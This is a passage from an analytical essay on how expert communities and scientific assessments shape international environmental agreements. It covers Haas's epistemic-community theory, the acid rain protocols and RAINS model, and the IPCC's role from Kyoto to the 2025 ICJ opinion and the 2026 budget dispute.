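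Experts begin to gain influence when officials are uncertain, either because they can only partly estimate a problem's consequences or because the success of their policy depends on what other states do. Officials often look for help only after a crisis or a failed policy. Raw data would be of little use to them then, because they need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and what would probably follow from each course of action.

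Haas called the next step interpretation. Experts can tell officials directly where the country's interests lie, or they can draw attention to one aspect of the problem and let officials work out the interests themselves. They can also show that some options would fail, which leaves ministers with fewer to choose from.

In the last step, institutionalization, members of the network take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, or join the committees that advise them. Their views can then keep influencing policy after the crisis that brought the experts in has ended. If this happens in several countries at once, the governments tend to reach similar conclusions and can agree more easily. Haas thought cooperation established this way might continue even after the states that pushed for it lost the power to compel others.

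If the theory is right, governments should rely on experts most after shocks and on unfamiliar subjects, where ministers have no firm views. Countries where the expert network is established should change position before those where it is not, and the treaty should resemble what the experts proposed. Evidence against the theory would include governments settling their positions before the experts became involved, or countries with and without such experts changing position at the same time. Haas advised researchers to compare both kinds of country, examine policy before and after the experts became active, and identify plausible outcomes that the experts had prevented.

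He also set limits on what experts could achieve. How far states follow them, he wrote, "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". He based this partly on John Ikenberry's article in the same issue, about British and American plans for the postwar economy. In that case, experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. What the experts believe also matters, because their agreement can end the search for common rules. When governments tried to coordinate policy on international commodities, the new expert consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

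The condition about power makes the theory more believable but also harder to refute. A researcher can credit experts' knowledge when they succeed and blame opposition from powerful states when they fail. Researchers can avoid this problem only by judging the strength of the opposition before they look at the result.

### Objections to the theory

Governments may choose experts who already agree with them. Haas partly accepted this, acknowledging that officials sometimes want advice only to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails, and that the experts then work out only the details. But he argued that experts brought in for political reasons can still move policy towards goals the officials never intended. The early IPCC partly supports his argument, because agencies that hoped to postpone a climate convention helped to create a panel that made other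 governments more willing to negotiate one. The ozone network fits his argument less well, because its influence in Washington depended so much on who ran the EPA.

Another complaint is that scholars chose successful cases. Demortain (2017) notes that they used the concept to study "iconic cases" of governments converging on the same policy. Convergence is the outcome the theory has to explain, so these cases alone cannot show how often networks of experts fail.

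The 1992 special issue was less one-sided than this suggests. It covered five epistemic communities and two similar groups. One of its subjects was whaling, where whale biologists competed for influence with the whaling industry and environmental campaigners. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a binding moratorium on all commercial whaling, which went further than its own scientific committee had recommended.

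The whaling case is also relevant to the political scientist David Toke's complaint that Haas credits experts with influence that belongs to interest groups and social movements. In *Epistemic Communities*, a reply to Toke, Dunlop accepted that the theory has trouble with the relations between experts and other groups, but rejected his charge that it treats experts, or their knowledge, as superior. She is probably right about what Haas meant. Toke's practical point still holds, though, because a researcher who looks only for experts will tend to find that experts mattered.

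Later scholars tried to explain why only some expert communities succeed. Cross (2013), in *Rethinking Epistemic Communities*, proposed that more cohesive communities are likely to have more influence, and called for comparative research. This is hard to test because a community that has succeeded tends to look united afterwards. Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, observes that public health experts often equate influence with passing on knowledge, and blame poor communication when governments ignore them. Political scientists are more likely to look for political causes.

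Karen Litfin and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, made a more basic objection. In Haas's chain, knowledge forms among experts and then influences governments. Litfin's account of the ozone talks rejects that separation because knowledge and power act on each other throughout. The people who produce a finding may have little say in how others frame it. Jasanoff, as quoted by Grundmann, observed that expert advisers seem aware that their work is a "hybrid activity" that mixes scientific evidence with a good deal of social and political judgement. If so, a researcher cannot isolate the experts' beliefs as a separate cause of the policy.

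*Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* adds that experts in Haas's approach have power because they have the authority to define the problem, although this is not called power in the theory. That criticism is a little unfair, since on his second page Haas described control over knowledge as an important dimension of power.

Haas accepted in 1992 that social conditions shape technical advice, but denied that they shape all advice in the same way. He pointed out that a company's atmospheric scientists had kept to their views on ozone even though those views hurt its immediate business. In *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics* (2018), he agreed that science operates "within a political space" but maintained that political actors grant it authority according to criteria that researchers can identify.

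The example of the company scientists is good evidence that experts do not merely repeat what their employers want. It does not address Litfin's concern, which was how other people use scientific findings. American and European officials, for example, drew opposite conclusions from similar ozone projections.

### Why Haas doubts that the IPCC fits

Scholars disagree about whether the IPCC is an epistemic community. The political scientist Matthew Paterson, quoted by Hughes in *Governments*, wrote in 1996 that the panel showed "the epistemic community at its most organised". Haas regards it as an attempt by governments to regain control over the scientists, and over a diplomatic process that had risen too quickly up the political agenda in the 1980s. INGSA's case study supports Haas's account of governments' motives, describing US government departments as keen to ensure official oversight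 of such important research.

His doubts follow from the definition. Governments approve the outline of each IPCC report, nominate the authors, elect the panel's officers and approve the final summary. The experts therefore do not choose their colleagues or questions, and they share control of the summary's final content with diplomats. The IPCC's rules also keep it from recommending policies, so it lacks the common policy aim that Haas requires. The informal network behind the 1985 Villach conference had such an aim and fits his theory much better.

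Many scholars of the IPCC now prefer to call it a boundary organization, a term from David Guston. Such an organization stands between science and politics, includes people from both and answers to both. On this view, the reports are useful because governments are involved. Hughes uses the concept but thinks Haas's criticism "cannot be completely dismissed", because governments have tried harder to control the findings as the stakes in climate policy have risen.

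The disagreement matters for the design of other panels. If Haas is right, a panel of independent experts should influence governments more than a panel of states. Jean Ripert's testimony about the 1992 convention suggests the opposite, at least for governments that knew little about the climate when they joined. But membership does not guarantee that a government learns much. According to Hughes, only about half of the IPCC's 195 member states regularly send anyone to its plenary meetings. At the 2010 meeting in Busan, South Korea, she found that ten countries made 64 per cent of the interventions from the floor.

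### How often assessments have influence

William Clark led Harvard's Global Environmental Assessment project from the mid-1990s. Its main results are in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson. The Harvard researchers studied what particular audiences had done with assessments, whereas Haas and his contributors had studied groups of experts.

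Several of the book's case studies compare places or periods in which people had similar information and used it differently. Wendy Torrance asked why the Villach conference drew political attention to climate change when earlier assessments with much the same message had not. Frank Biermann examined how Indian experts and officials received global assessments of climate and biodiversity, in which few Indians had taken part. Other chapters deal with European air pollution, persistent organic pollutants and the safety of genetically modified organisms. Some chapters have little to do with treaties. Susanne Moser studied how Maine and Hawaii responded to forecasts of sea-level rise, Anthony Patt studied Zimbabwean farmers who received seasonal climate forecasts, and Cash studied groundwater management on the Great Plains.

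The editors found that influential assessments were "the exception rather than the rule". This is not a measured rate, because nobody has a full list of assessments to sample from. Their cases probably overrepresent influential assessments, though, since researchers are more likely to have heard of an assessment that somebody used. Similarly, Haas noted in 1992 that studies of scientists' effects on American policy had found their influence slight and short-lived at best.

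It counts heavily against the strong version of the claim, that consensus eventually leads to regulation. It counts less against Haas, who expected experts to succeed only under certain conditions. It also makes the ozone panels a poor guide to what a new panel will probably achieve, since people remember them for having worked.

Much of the influence the Harvard researchers found was indirect. A report rarely made a minister change a policy, but more often affected later arguments about policy. It could draw officials' attention to a subject they had ignored, bring new groups into the debate, change which questions people treated as settled, or make them aware of an option. Taking part could also train scientists in countries with few specialists and introduce them to colleagues whom their governments would later consult. These effects can take a decade or more, so a study that checks for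 new laws two years after publication will miss them. But the longer the delay, the more other causes may have affected the outcome, and a researcher determined to find indirect influence can nearly always find some.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues set out the project's best-known idea, that an assessment is likely to influence people who see it as salient, credible and legitimate. People see an assessment as salient if it bears on choices they face, credible if they think its evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of their interests and values.

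Each audience makes these judgements for itself, so the same report can do well with one and badly with another. A global climate assessment by leading American and European scientists might satisfy American officials on every count and still seem to an Indian official like a rich countries' document. An assessment that fails badly on any one count will probably have little effect on that audience, even if it does well on the others.

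Improving one attribute often weakens another. Inviting authors from more countries makes a report more legitimate, but may delay it until after the decision it was supposed to inform. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant to them, but outsiders may suspect that the officials chose the conclusions too. A panel that keeps officials away protects its scientific reputation but risks answering questions nobody in government has asked. These trade-offs are not always severe, and some measures improve more than one attribute. For example, the ozone treaty's technical panel recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs, which made its reports more practical and more accurate.

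Heink, Marquard and colleagues argued in a 2015 article on evaluating science advice that the three attributes are hard to measure because the terms are ambiguous and their meanings overlap. For instance, a balanced team of authors could count as evidence of credibility or of legitimacy. Dunn and Laing (2017) objected that the attributes reflect researchers' concerns more than policymakers', and proposed others such as timing and accessibility.

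The theory also risks circular reasoning. Officials who used a report will probably call it relevant and trustworthy, and those who rejected it will say it was neither. Opponents of regulation also have a reason to call a report biased. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to ask officials what they think of an assessment before those officials decide whether to act on it. Without such evidence, the three attributes work better as a checklist for people designing a panel than as an explanation of why a past panel succeeded.

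### Acid rain and the 1979 convention

European acid rain is a useful case for both theories because scientists were involved from the beginning and the treaties changed a great deal over fifteen years. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air. The acid falls with rain and snow, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away, and damages lakes and soils. The Swedish scientist Svante Odén put the problem on the political agenda with a newspaper article in October 1967, according to a history published by IVL, the Swedish Environmental Research Institute.

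Scandinavian governments had a strong interest in a treaty. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the acid pollution that fell on the region came from abroad, according to AirClim (2007), a Swedish environmental organization, so their own laws could do little about it. During the 1970s the OECD ran a research project that measured and modeled how sulphur crossed borders. It confirmed that countries polluted one another, but Britain and West Germany, two of the largest sources, continued to resist controls.

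States signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979. Cold War diplomacy was an important reason. The Soviet Union wanted subjects on which East and West could cooperate, and air pollution was less sensitive than arms or human rights. The convention obliged states to try to limit air pollution and to exchange information, but it set no numerical targets.

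In 1985 a protocol added a numerical target, requiring each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. A group of willing governments had adopted 30 per cent as a round number, although nobody had calculated that it would save the lakes, and several of them were on course to meet it anyway. West Germany had switched from opposing emission cuts to supporting them in 1982, when Germans came to fear that acid rain was killing their forests. The forests proved more resilient than many scientists had expected. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign the protocol.

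Up to this point, neither theory explains much that interests and public alarm do not already explain. Odén and others had identified the cause, and without them there would have been nothing to negotiate. But governments agreed on a binding cut before experts could tell them how large it should be, much as they did for CFCs in 1987.

### The RAINS model and the 1994 sulphur protocol

For the next sulphur protocol, negotiators instead worked from estimates of how much acid nature could absorb, known as critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long term. Critical loads vary a great deal with the soil, because limestone neutralizes acid and the thin soils over Scandinavian granite do not. A tonne of sulphur can therefore do serious damage in one place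 and hardly any in another, so equal percentage cuts for every country make little ecological sense.

Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which scientific bodies from East and West had founded near Vienna in 1972, built a computer model called RAINS to work with this information. It combined estimates of each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them with tables showing where the sulphur came down. It then compared the deposition in each square of a map of Europe with the critical load there. Users could enter a set of national cuts and see the result. They could also run the model backwards, in what IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* calls "optimization mode", by choosing a level of protection and finding the cheapest way to reach it. In simplified form, the problem was:

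Minimize Σᵢ cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σᵢ aᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every square j

Here Eᵢ is the sulphur that country i emits, and cᵢ(Eᵢ) is the country's cost of keeping emissions down to that level. aᵢⱼ is the fraction of those emissions that lands in square j, bⱼ is the background deposition there, and Dⱼ is the most deposition that negotiators are willing to accept there.

Suppose sensitive lakes lie in one square and negotiators want 10 tonnes less sulphur to fall on it. One country can cut emissions for $300 a tonne, but only a tenth of its sulphur reaches the lakes, so it would have to cut 100 tonnes at a cost of $30,000. A second country pays $600 a tonne, but half of its sulphur reaches the lakes, so it would have to cut only 20 tonnes, for $12,000. The model would assign the cut to the second country, although each tonne costs twice as much there.

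Governments could not reach the critical loads everywhere, even with the best equipment available. The negotiators therefore aimed to close 60 per cent of the gap, in each square, between deposition in 1990 and the load that would protect 95 per cent of the ecosystems. If a square received 20 units of sulphur in 1990 and its critical load was 5, the gap was 15, and closing 60 per cent of it meant cutting deposition by 9 units, to 11.

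States signed the protocol in Oslo in June 1994. It set a separate limit for each country, as these examples show:

| Country | Cut from 1980 by 2000 | By 2005 | By 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83% | 87% | No further cut |
| Sweden | 80% | No further cut | No further cut |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Poland | 37% | 47% | 66% |
| Spain | 35% | No further cut | No further cut |

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the center of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. The institute has an interest in making this claim, but the protocol's terms support it. Without a calculation of where sulphur fell and what it damaged, negotiators would have had little basis for such different limits and would probably have argued over another uniform percentage.

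The case fits much of Haas's account. Officials who wanted to go beyond 30 per cent did not know who should cut how much, so they had good reason to seek help. A network of modelers, soil scientists and sympathetic officials offered an answer, and its members held positions in the convention's working groups. But diplomats had created those positions after states signed a treaty, so the experts became established inside institutions near the beginning of the process instead of at the end. UNECE (2019), the UN commission that oversees the convention, credits the convention's success partly to the trust that scientists and policymakers developed through these contacts.

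The Harvard researchers' approach better explains why governments accepted this particular model. Negotiators could use RAINS to answer the question they had. The model drew on a monitoring network that European scientists had run for years, and governments supplied critical-load maps of their own territory. Its builders also took care to win support on both sides of the Iron Curtain. IIASA's *The RAINS Model of Acidification* (1991) has a foreword by the Dutch and Polish environment ministers, dated July 1989. The trade-offs were present too, since a government that provides its own data is more likely to trust the results but can also shade the figures in its favor.

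Assessments influenced some audiences more than others, as one would expect from the three attributes. Stacy VanDeveer, who wrote the chapter on European air pollution in the Harvard book, found that the convention's science had much less influence in Central and Eastern Europe than in the West. After 1989, the eastern governments were more concerned with joining the European Union and adopted its rules for that reason.

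The critical load also illustrates Litfin and Jasanoff's point. Chemists can estimate how much acid a soil will neutralize, but they cannot determine whether 5 per cent of ecosystems may go unprotected or whether closing 60 per cent of a gap is enough. Those were political choices, and the model turned them into national limits that looked like scientific results. This does not make the science less influential, since negotiators may have found it easier to accept a limit from a calculation than from a rival government.

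The model's contribution to reducing pollution is uncertain. IIASA reports that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60 per cent in twenty years and credits close collaboration between scientists and policymakers. But a 1988 European Community directive had already required cuts at large power stations, heavy industry in Eastern Europe collapsed after 1989, and British electricity companies were replacing coal with cheaper natural gas.

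Britain gives the clearest evidence of influence, because it had been the most prominent Western European government to refuse the 1985 protocol. One of its objections was that the 30 per cent figure had no scientific basis. The critical loads method met that objection, and British officials came to support it. That made it difficult for them to reject the results, which implied large British cuts. They bargained over the timing instead, and got until 2010 to make a cut that Sweden agreed to make by 2000.

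## Climate since 1993: firmer findings and changing obligations

The climate convention of 1992 set a non-binding emissions target for industrial countries. Over the next thirty years the IPCC became steadily more certain that people were warming the planet, but states did not accept correspondingly tighter limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the only treaty to set binding limits on countries' total greenhouse gas emissions, followed the most cautious of the IPCC's findings in this period.

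| IPCC report | Human influence on the climate | Nearest agreement | What states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "Discernible", on the balance of evidence | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding limits for industrial countries |
| 2007 | "Very likely" the cause of most warming since about 1950 | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Voluntary pledges |
| 2013–14 | "Extremely likely" the dominant cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 | A duty to set a target, but not to meet it |
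| 2021–23 | "Unequivocally" the cause of global warming | First global stocktake, 2023 | A call to contribute to shared aims |

The IPCC uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90 per cent and "extremely likely" for at least 95 per cent. In 2001, between Kyoto and Copenhagen, it chose "likely", which means at least 66 per cent.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The parties had decided to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol before the IPCC finished its 1995 report, so the finished report cannot have caused that decision. Meeting in Berlin in April 1995, they agreed that the convention's commitments were inadequate and that industrial countries needed new ones for the years after 2000, but that developing countries would take on no new ones. IPCC delegates did not settle on the word "discernible" until that November in Madrid, after objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait.

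The report may have influenced the American position. In July 1996 Timothy Wirth, who led the American delegation, told other governments that the United States accepted the IPCC's findings and now supported a binding target, which it had refused in 1992. This is the clearest case of a reluctant government changing its position on climate limits soon after a report. But by then Bill Clinton had replaced George H. W. Bush as president, and Clinton's officials had already accepted the Berlin decision.

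States adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. It limited each industrial country's emissions of six kinds of greenhouse gas, averaged over 2008 to 2012.

| Country | Limit compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| European Community | 8 per cent below |
| United States | 7 per cent below |
| Japan and Canada | 6 per cent below |
| Russia | Same level |
| Australia | 8 per cent above |

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut by 8 per cent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. To emit more, it could buy unused allowances from other countries or pay for cuts in developing ones. If it emitted 470 million tonnes without covering the excess in these ways, it would lose 13 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period, the 10 million excess plus a 30 per cent penalty. A government could escape the penalty by refusing to accept a limit for the next period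 or by leaving the treaty, as Canada announced in 2011 that it would.

The US Senate had rejected the Kyoto Protocol's basic design before the Kyoto conference began. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any protocol that bound industrial countries without setting commitments for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it. *Estimates of the Costs of Kyoto Marrakesh versus the McKibbin Wilcoxen Blueprint* (2004) describes the eventual American withdrawal as a public acknowledgment that the protocol "was already dead in the United States".

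President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, in a letter that cited the Senate vote, the harm to the economy and the exemption of China and India. He also mentioned that scientific knowledge was incomplete. The White House soon asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the IPCC's conclusions. In June the Academy broadly agreed with them, but Bush still refused to join, so scientific doubt was evidently not the main obstacle.

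The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States. The 36 countries that took part fully in the first commitment period all complied, nine of them by using the trading rules to cover emissions above their limits. Writing in 2007, Sunstein had expected widespread violations. The collapse of industry in Eastern Europe after 1989 and the recession of 2008 made compliance much easier.

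### What Kyoto would have cost the United States

Sunstein explains the fate of the two protocols mainly by what American officials thought their own country would gain and lose. For Kyoto, he relies on estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from separate studies with different methods, so only the large difference between the columns means much.

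| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | About $170 | About 4 cents |

Kyoto's estimated benefits were small partly because it limited only industrial countries' emissions and so would have slowed warming very little. If the United States had acted alone, it would have paid about as much as under Kyoto and gained almost nothing.

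On these numbers, more scientific certainty could not have made Kyoto attractive. Even an official who was certain about climate change would have expected Kyoto to cost the United States 27 times what it gained, if they accepted Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates. For the Montreal Protocol, a 1 per cent chance that the ozone models were right was reason enough for support. The IPCC had been reducing doubt about whether people were changing the climate, while the American objection concerned the terms of the agreement.

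The estimates are open to dispute. Sunstein does not endorse them and cites economists who think such studies understate the harm from warming. His argument requires only that officials of both parties believed Kyoto was a bad bargain. Some studies during Clinton's presidency predicted low costs, but even many executive branch officials did not accept those predictions. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that the comparison neglects how many more human activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss. The criticism is fair, but this difference also helps explain why the estimated costs were so much higher for Kyoto.

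A more serious problem is that the calculation treats Kyoto as the whole of climate policy, while Kyoto's supporters saw it as a first step, as the 1987 ozone limits had been. Sunstein acknowledges this possibility but sets it aside. The first ozone limits, however, were worth adopting even if nothing followed them, so American officials did not have to trust other governments to continue. A government that joined Kyoto for the sake of later agreements had to believe that China and India would eventually accept limits too.

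National costs and benefits explain why the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol better than they explain why other rich countries joined. The 1990 base year made ratification easier for Europe, because German and British emissions had since fallen, largely for reasons unrelated to climate policy. But European voters also cared more about climate change than American voters did.

### From binding limits to national pledges

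The IPCC's 2007 report gave negotiators something closer to a target. It summarized studies in which industrial countries cut emissions to 25–40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, as part of a global effort to hold greenhouse gases at a relatively low concentration. At talks in Bali that December, the European Union wanted this range in the negotiating mandate. The United States, Canada, Japan and Russia objected, and the parties compromised on a footnote citing pages of the IPCC report.

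Two years later in Copenhagen, a group of leaders including Barack Obama and Wen Jiabao wrote a short accord in which countries would list their own targets. Several governments objected, so the conference only took note of it. The accord mentioned "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, although the IPCC had not recommended any limit. The European Union had chosen that figure in 1996. The parties formally adopted the goal in Cancún in 2010, citing the 2007 report. A year later in Durban, they noted a "significant gap" between what countries had pledged and what the goal required.

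Some countries kept binding limits under Kyoto for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. But the United States had never joined, Canada had left, and Japan and Russia refused new limits. The remaining countries produced only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought nearly every country into one system. Its duties vary in force, often according to a single verb.

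| What the agreement asks | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Set a national target, with a new one every five years | Binding |
| Pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting it | Binding, but only as to effort |
| Report emissions and progress | Binding |
| Industrial countries help to pay for action in developing ones | Binding, but with no amount for each country |
| Make each target stronger than the last | Disputed, because the text uses "will" instead of "shall" |
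| Industrial countries set absolute limits for their whole economy | Not binding ("should") |
| Meet the target | Not binding |

The final draft used "shall" for the absolute limits in the second-last row. American officials noticed this hours before adoption and said they could not accept it, and the French hosts changed the word as a typographical correction. The lawyer Michael Gerrard, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American withdrawal from climate bodies, says Obama took the position that he could join the agreement without the Senate because it "did not impose binding legal obligations" on the United States. A treaty with binding emissions limits would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

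Kyoto's design was hard to repeat because American senators had insisted in 1997 that they would accept binding limits only if developing countries such as China and India had them too. Those countries refused, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the problem and were still much richer per person. The IPCC's figures support the first part of that argument, since developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. Targets that each country chose for itself were one of the few arrangements both sides could accept.

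Obligations therefore loosened for industrial countries but tightened for most others. China had no target under Kyoto, but under Paris it must set one and report on its progress. Comparing only the strictness of the limits would miss that the weaker obligations cover more countries. The change still counts against the strong version of the claim, that regulation follows consensus, because industrial countries accepted weaker obligations as the science became firmer.

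The first global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years, ended in Dubai in December 2023. The parties repeated the IPCC's finding that emissions would have to fall by 43 per cent between 2019 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C. They called on countries to contribute, in ways that each would determine, to "transitioning away from fossil fuels", but did not require any country to accept a share of the 43 per cent cut.

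### A laboratory test of uncertainty

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in 2012 that suggests which kinds of uncertainty matter to negotiators. They put 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €20 in a fund, ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute, and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. But if the group contributed too few chips, each member lost a large part of their fund to a "catastrophe". Before deciding how much to contribute, the students could propose a group total and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

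The groups played under four sets of conditions. Where a value was uncertain, players knew only its range, and the experimenters drew the actual value at random afterwards.

| What players did not know | Chips needed | Loss to each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | Most groups avoided catastrophe |
| Size of the loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | Most groups avoided catastrophe |
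| Threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | Cooperation collapsed |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | Cooperation collapsed |

The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can prevent the catastrophe by also giving 15, which costs that player €6 and saves €15. If the threshold may lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. The player who gives it gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group as a whole would gain €2 from the same chip, so all the players would be better off if everyone contributed, even though each gains by holding back.

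Players who did not know the threshold still proposed ambitious totals, then gave much less. Governments similarly agreed on 2 °C but made pledges that fell short of it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several experiments of this kind and reports the same collapse in cooperation when the threshold is uncertain. It also reports that players cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so talk of "dangerous" climate change may have helped a little.

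Students sharing a few euros for an hour are a weak model of governments. All ten players were equally rich and faced the same loss, whereas countries differ greatly in both and can reward or punish one another over decades. The experiment is more useful for separating uncertainty about whether humans cause warming from uncertainty about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will bring. The IPCC has removed the first, a kind of uncertainty the players never faced, but has made much less progress on the second. Its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1990 and again in 2013, and narrowed to 2.5 to 4 °C only in 2021.

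By this reasoning, negotiators would benefit most from a precise estimate of where disaster begins, but such an estimate may not be possible for the climate. The IPCC finds that the risks grow with every increment of warming, and scientists cannot locate the tipping points of ice sheets or forests precisely enough to base an emissions limit on them.

Research that lowers the cost of action may help more. In the experiment, if the expensive chips had cost €0.15 instead of €1, a player whose group had already contributed 100 chips would have gained by adding one more, even without knowing the threshold. The ozone treaty's technical panel supplied this kind of knowledge when it showed companies how to replace CFCs cheaply. Lower costs may also explain why negotiators could agree on CFCs in 1987 without knowing of any threshold.

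### The 1.5 °C report and the courts

The IPCC has probably influenced domestic policy more than treaty obligations. Its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, which the parties had requested in Paris, found that limiting warming to that level would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. At the climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report, and the parties welcomed only its timely completion. But in 2019 Britain wrote a net-zero target for 2050 into law after its official advisers had drawn on the report, and many other governments adopted similar targets.

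A panel's finding can therefore become a binding limit without a treaty if a government or court adopts it. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges took the figure from the bottom of the IPCC range referred to in the Bali footnote and based the duty on human rights law.

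In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires governments to do about the climate. The judges met privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other scientists in November 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025). They gave a unanimous opinion in July 2025. In the text published by the United Nations, the court wrote that it had relied primarily on IPCC reports, "which participants agree constitute the best available science". Those participants, including the United States, Russia, India and Kuwait, disagreed about almost everything else in the case.

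The court used those facts to give the Paris Agreement more force than many governments had assumed. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* (2025) reports that the court held that states do not have complete freedom over the content of their national targets. They must take care to make each target as ambitious as they can, and the court treated 1.5 °C as the goal to work towards. The judges also found that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate. Caroline Foster's *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* points out that the best available science also matters when a state judges the risk of such harm. A new IPCC report could therefore change a government's legal obligations even if that government has signed no new agreement.

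The opinion is advisory, so it does not bind states, and it set no emissions limit for any country. Its effect will depend largely on whether national courts follow it. The IPCC's contribution is easier to identify in the opinion than in the treaty talks, because the judges cited its findings throughout their account of the facts. The IPCC's intergovernmental form probably helped, since a government that has approved a summary line by line would struggle to dispute it in court.

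### The dispute reaches the panel

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations, including the climate convention and the IPCC. The administration called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). A state leaves the convention one year after it gives written notice. The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, so a government just stops taking part, as the United States had already done. In March 2025 the country missed a panel meeting for the first time since 1988.

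The United States had provided around 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, about $67 million, but gave nothing in 2025. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions on the next set of reports. Universities and foundations nominated or supported them in the government's place. American scientists can still help to write the reports, but the American government will not take part in approving the summaries. Its absence removes an opponent of strong wording, but could also make it easier for a future administration to reject the findings as ones the United States did not approve.

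The remaining governments could not agree on when the next reports should appear. The argument began in January 2024, and by October 2026 they had failed at six meetings in a row. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three main reports in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake that year. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya resisted, as Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports. At the October meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven possible timetables to four. These two show the main disagreement:

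| Report | Faster option | Slower option |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science | May 2028 | May 2028 |
| Impacts and adaptation | July 2028 | April 2029 |
| Ways to reduce emissions | September 2028 | July 2029 |

Both sides accepted the same date for the report on whether and how people are changing the climate, but they disagreed about the two reports most relevant to what governments should do and how soon. After thirty years of increasingly firm findings, the cause of warming had become the least controversial part of the panel's work.

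India argued that scientists from developing countries needed more time to take part and that the IPCC should not arrange its work around one treaty procedure. Bomzan (2026), writing for a network of campaign groups sympathetic to this view, notes in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025. The technical phase of the stocktake will end in June 2028, so even the faster timetable would deliver two of the reports too late for it. These objections are reasonable, but many of the poorest countries, which have the fewest officials to review drafts, wanted the faster schedule. A delay could also benefit Saudi Arabia and Russia, which export oil and gas, by keeping a new assessment of how to cut fossil fuel use out of the 2028 decisions. Nobody has produced documents showing how much this influenced them.

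The dispute then spread to the panel's budget. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia had warned that putting off the timetable might prevent the budget's approval, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). In October the delay did prevent approval, because some countries rejected budget proposals that they thought favored one schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Skea called the Addis Ababa meeting a "profound disappointment". Without a budget, the IPCC's staff could not have spent even existing funds on meetings of authors and governments in 2027.

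Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea described as a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor internet connections and unreliable electricity would make it hard to participate. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, told the French newspaper Le Figaro that the IPCC could continue its work only "under very difficult conditions" (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)).

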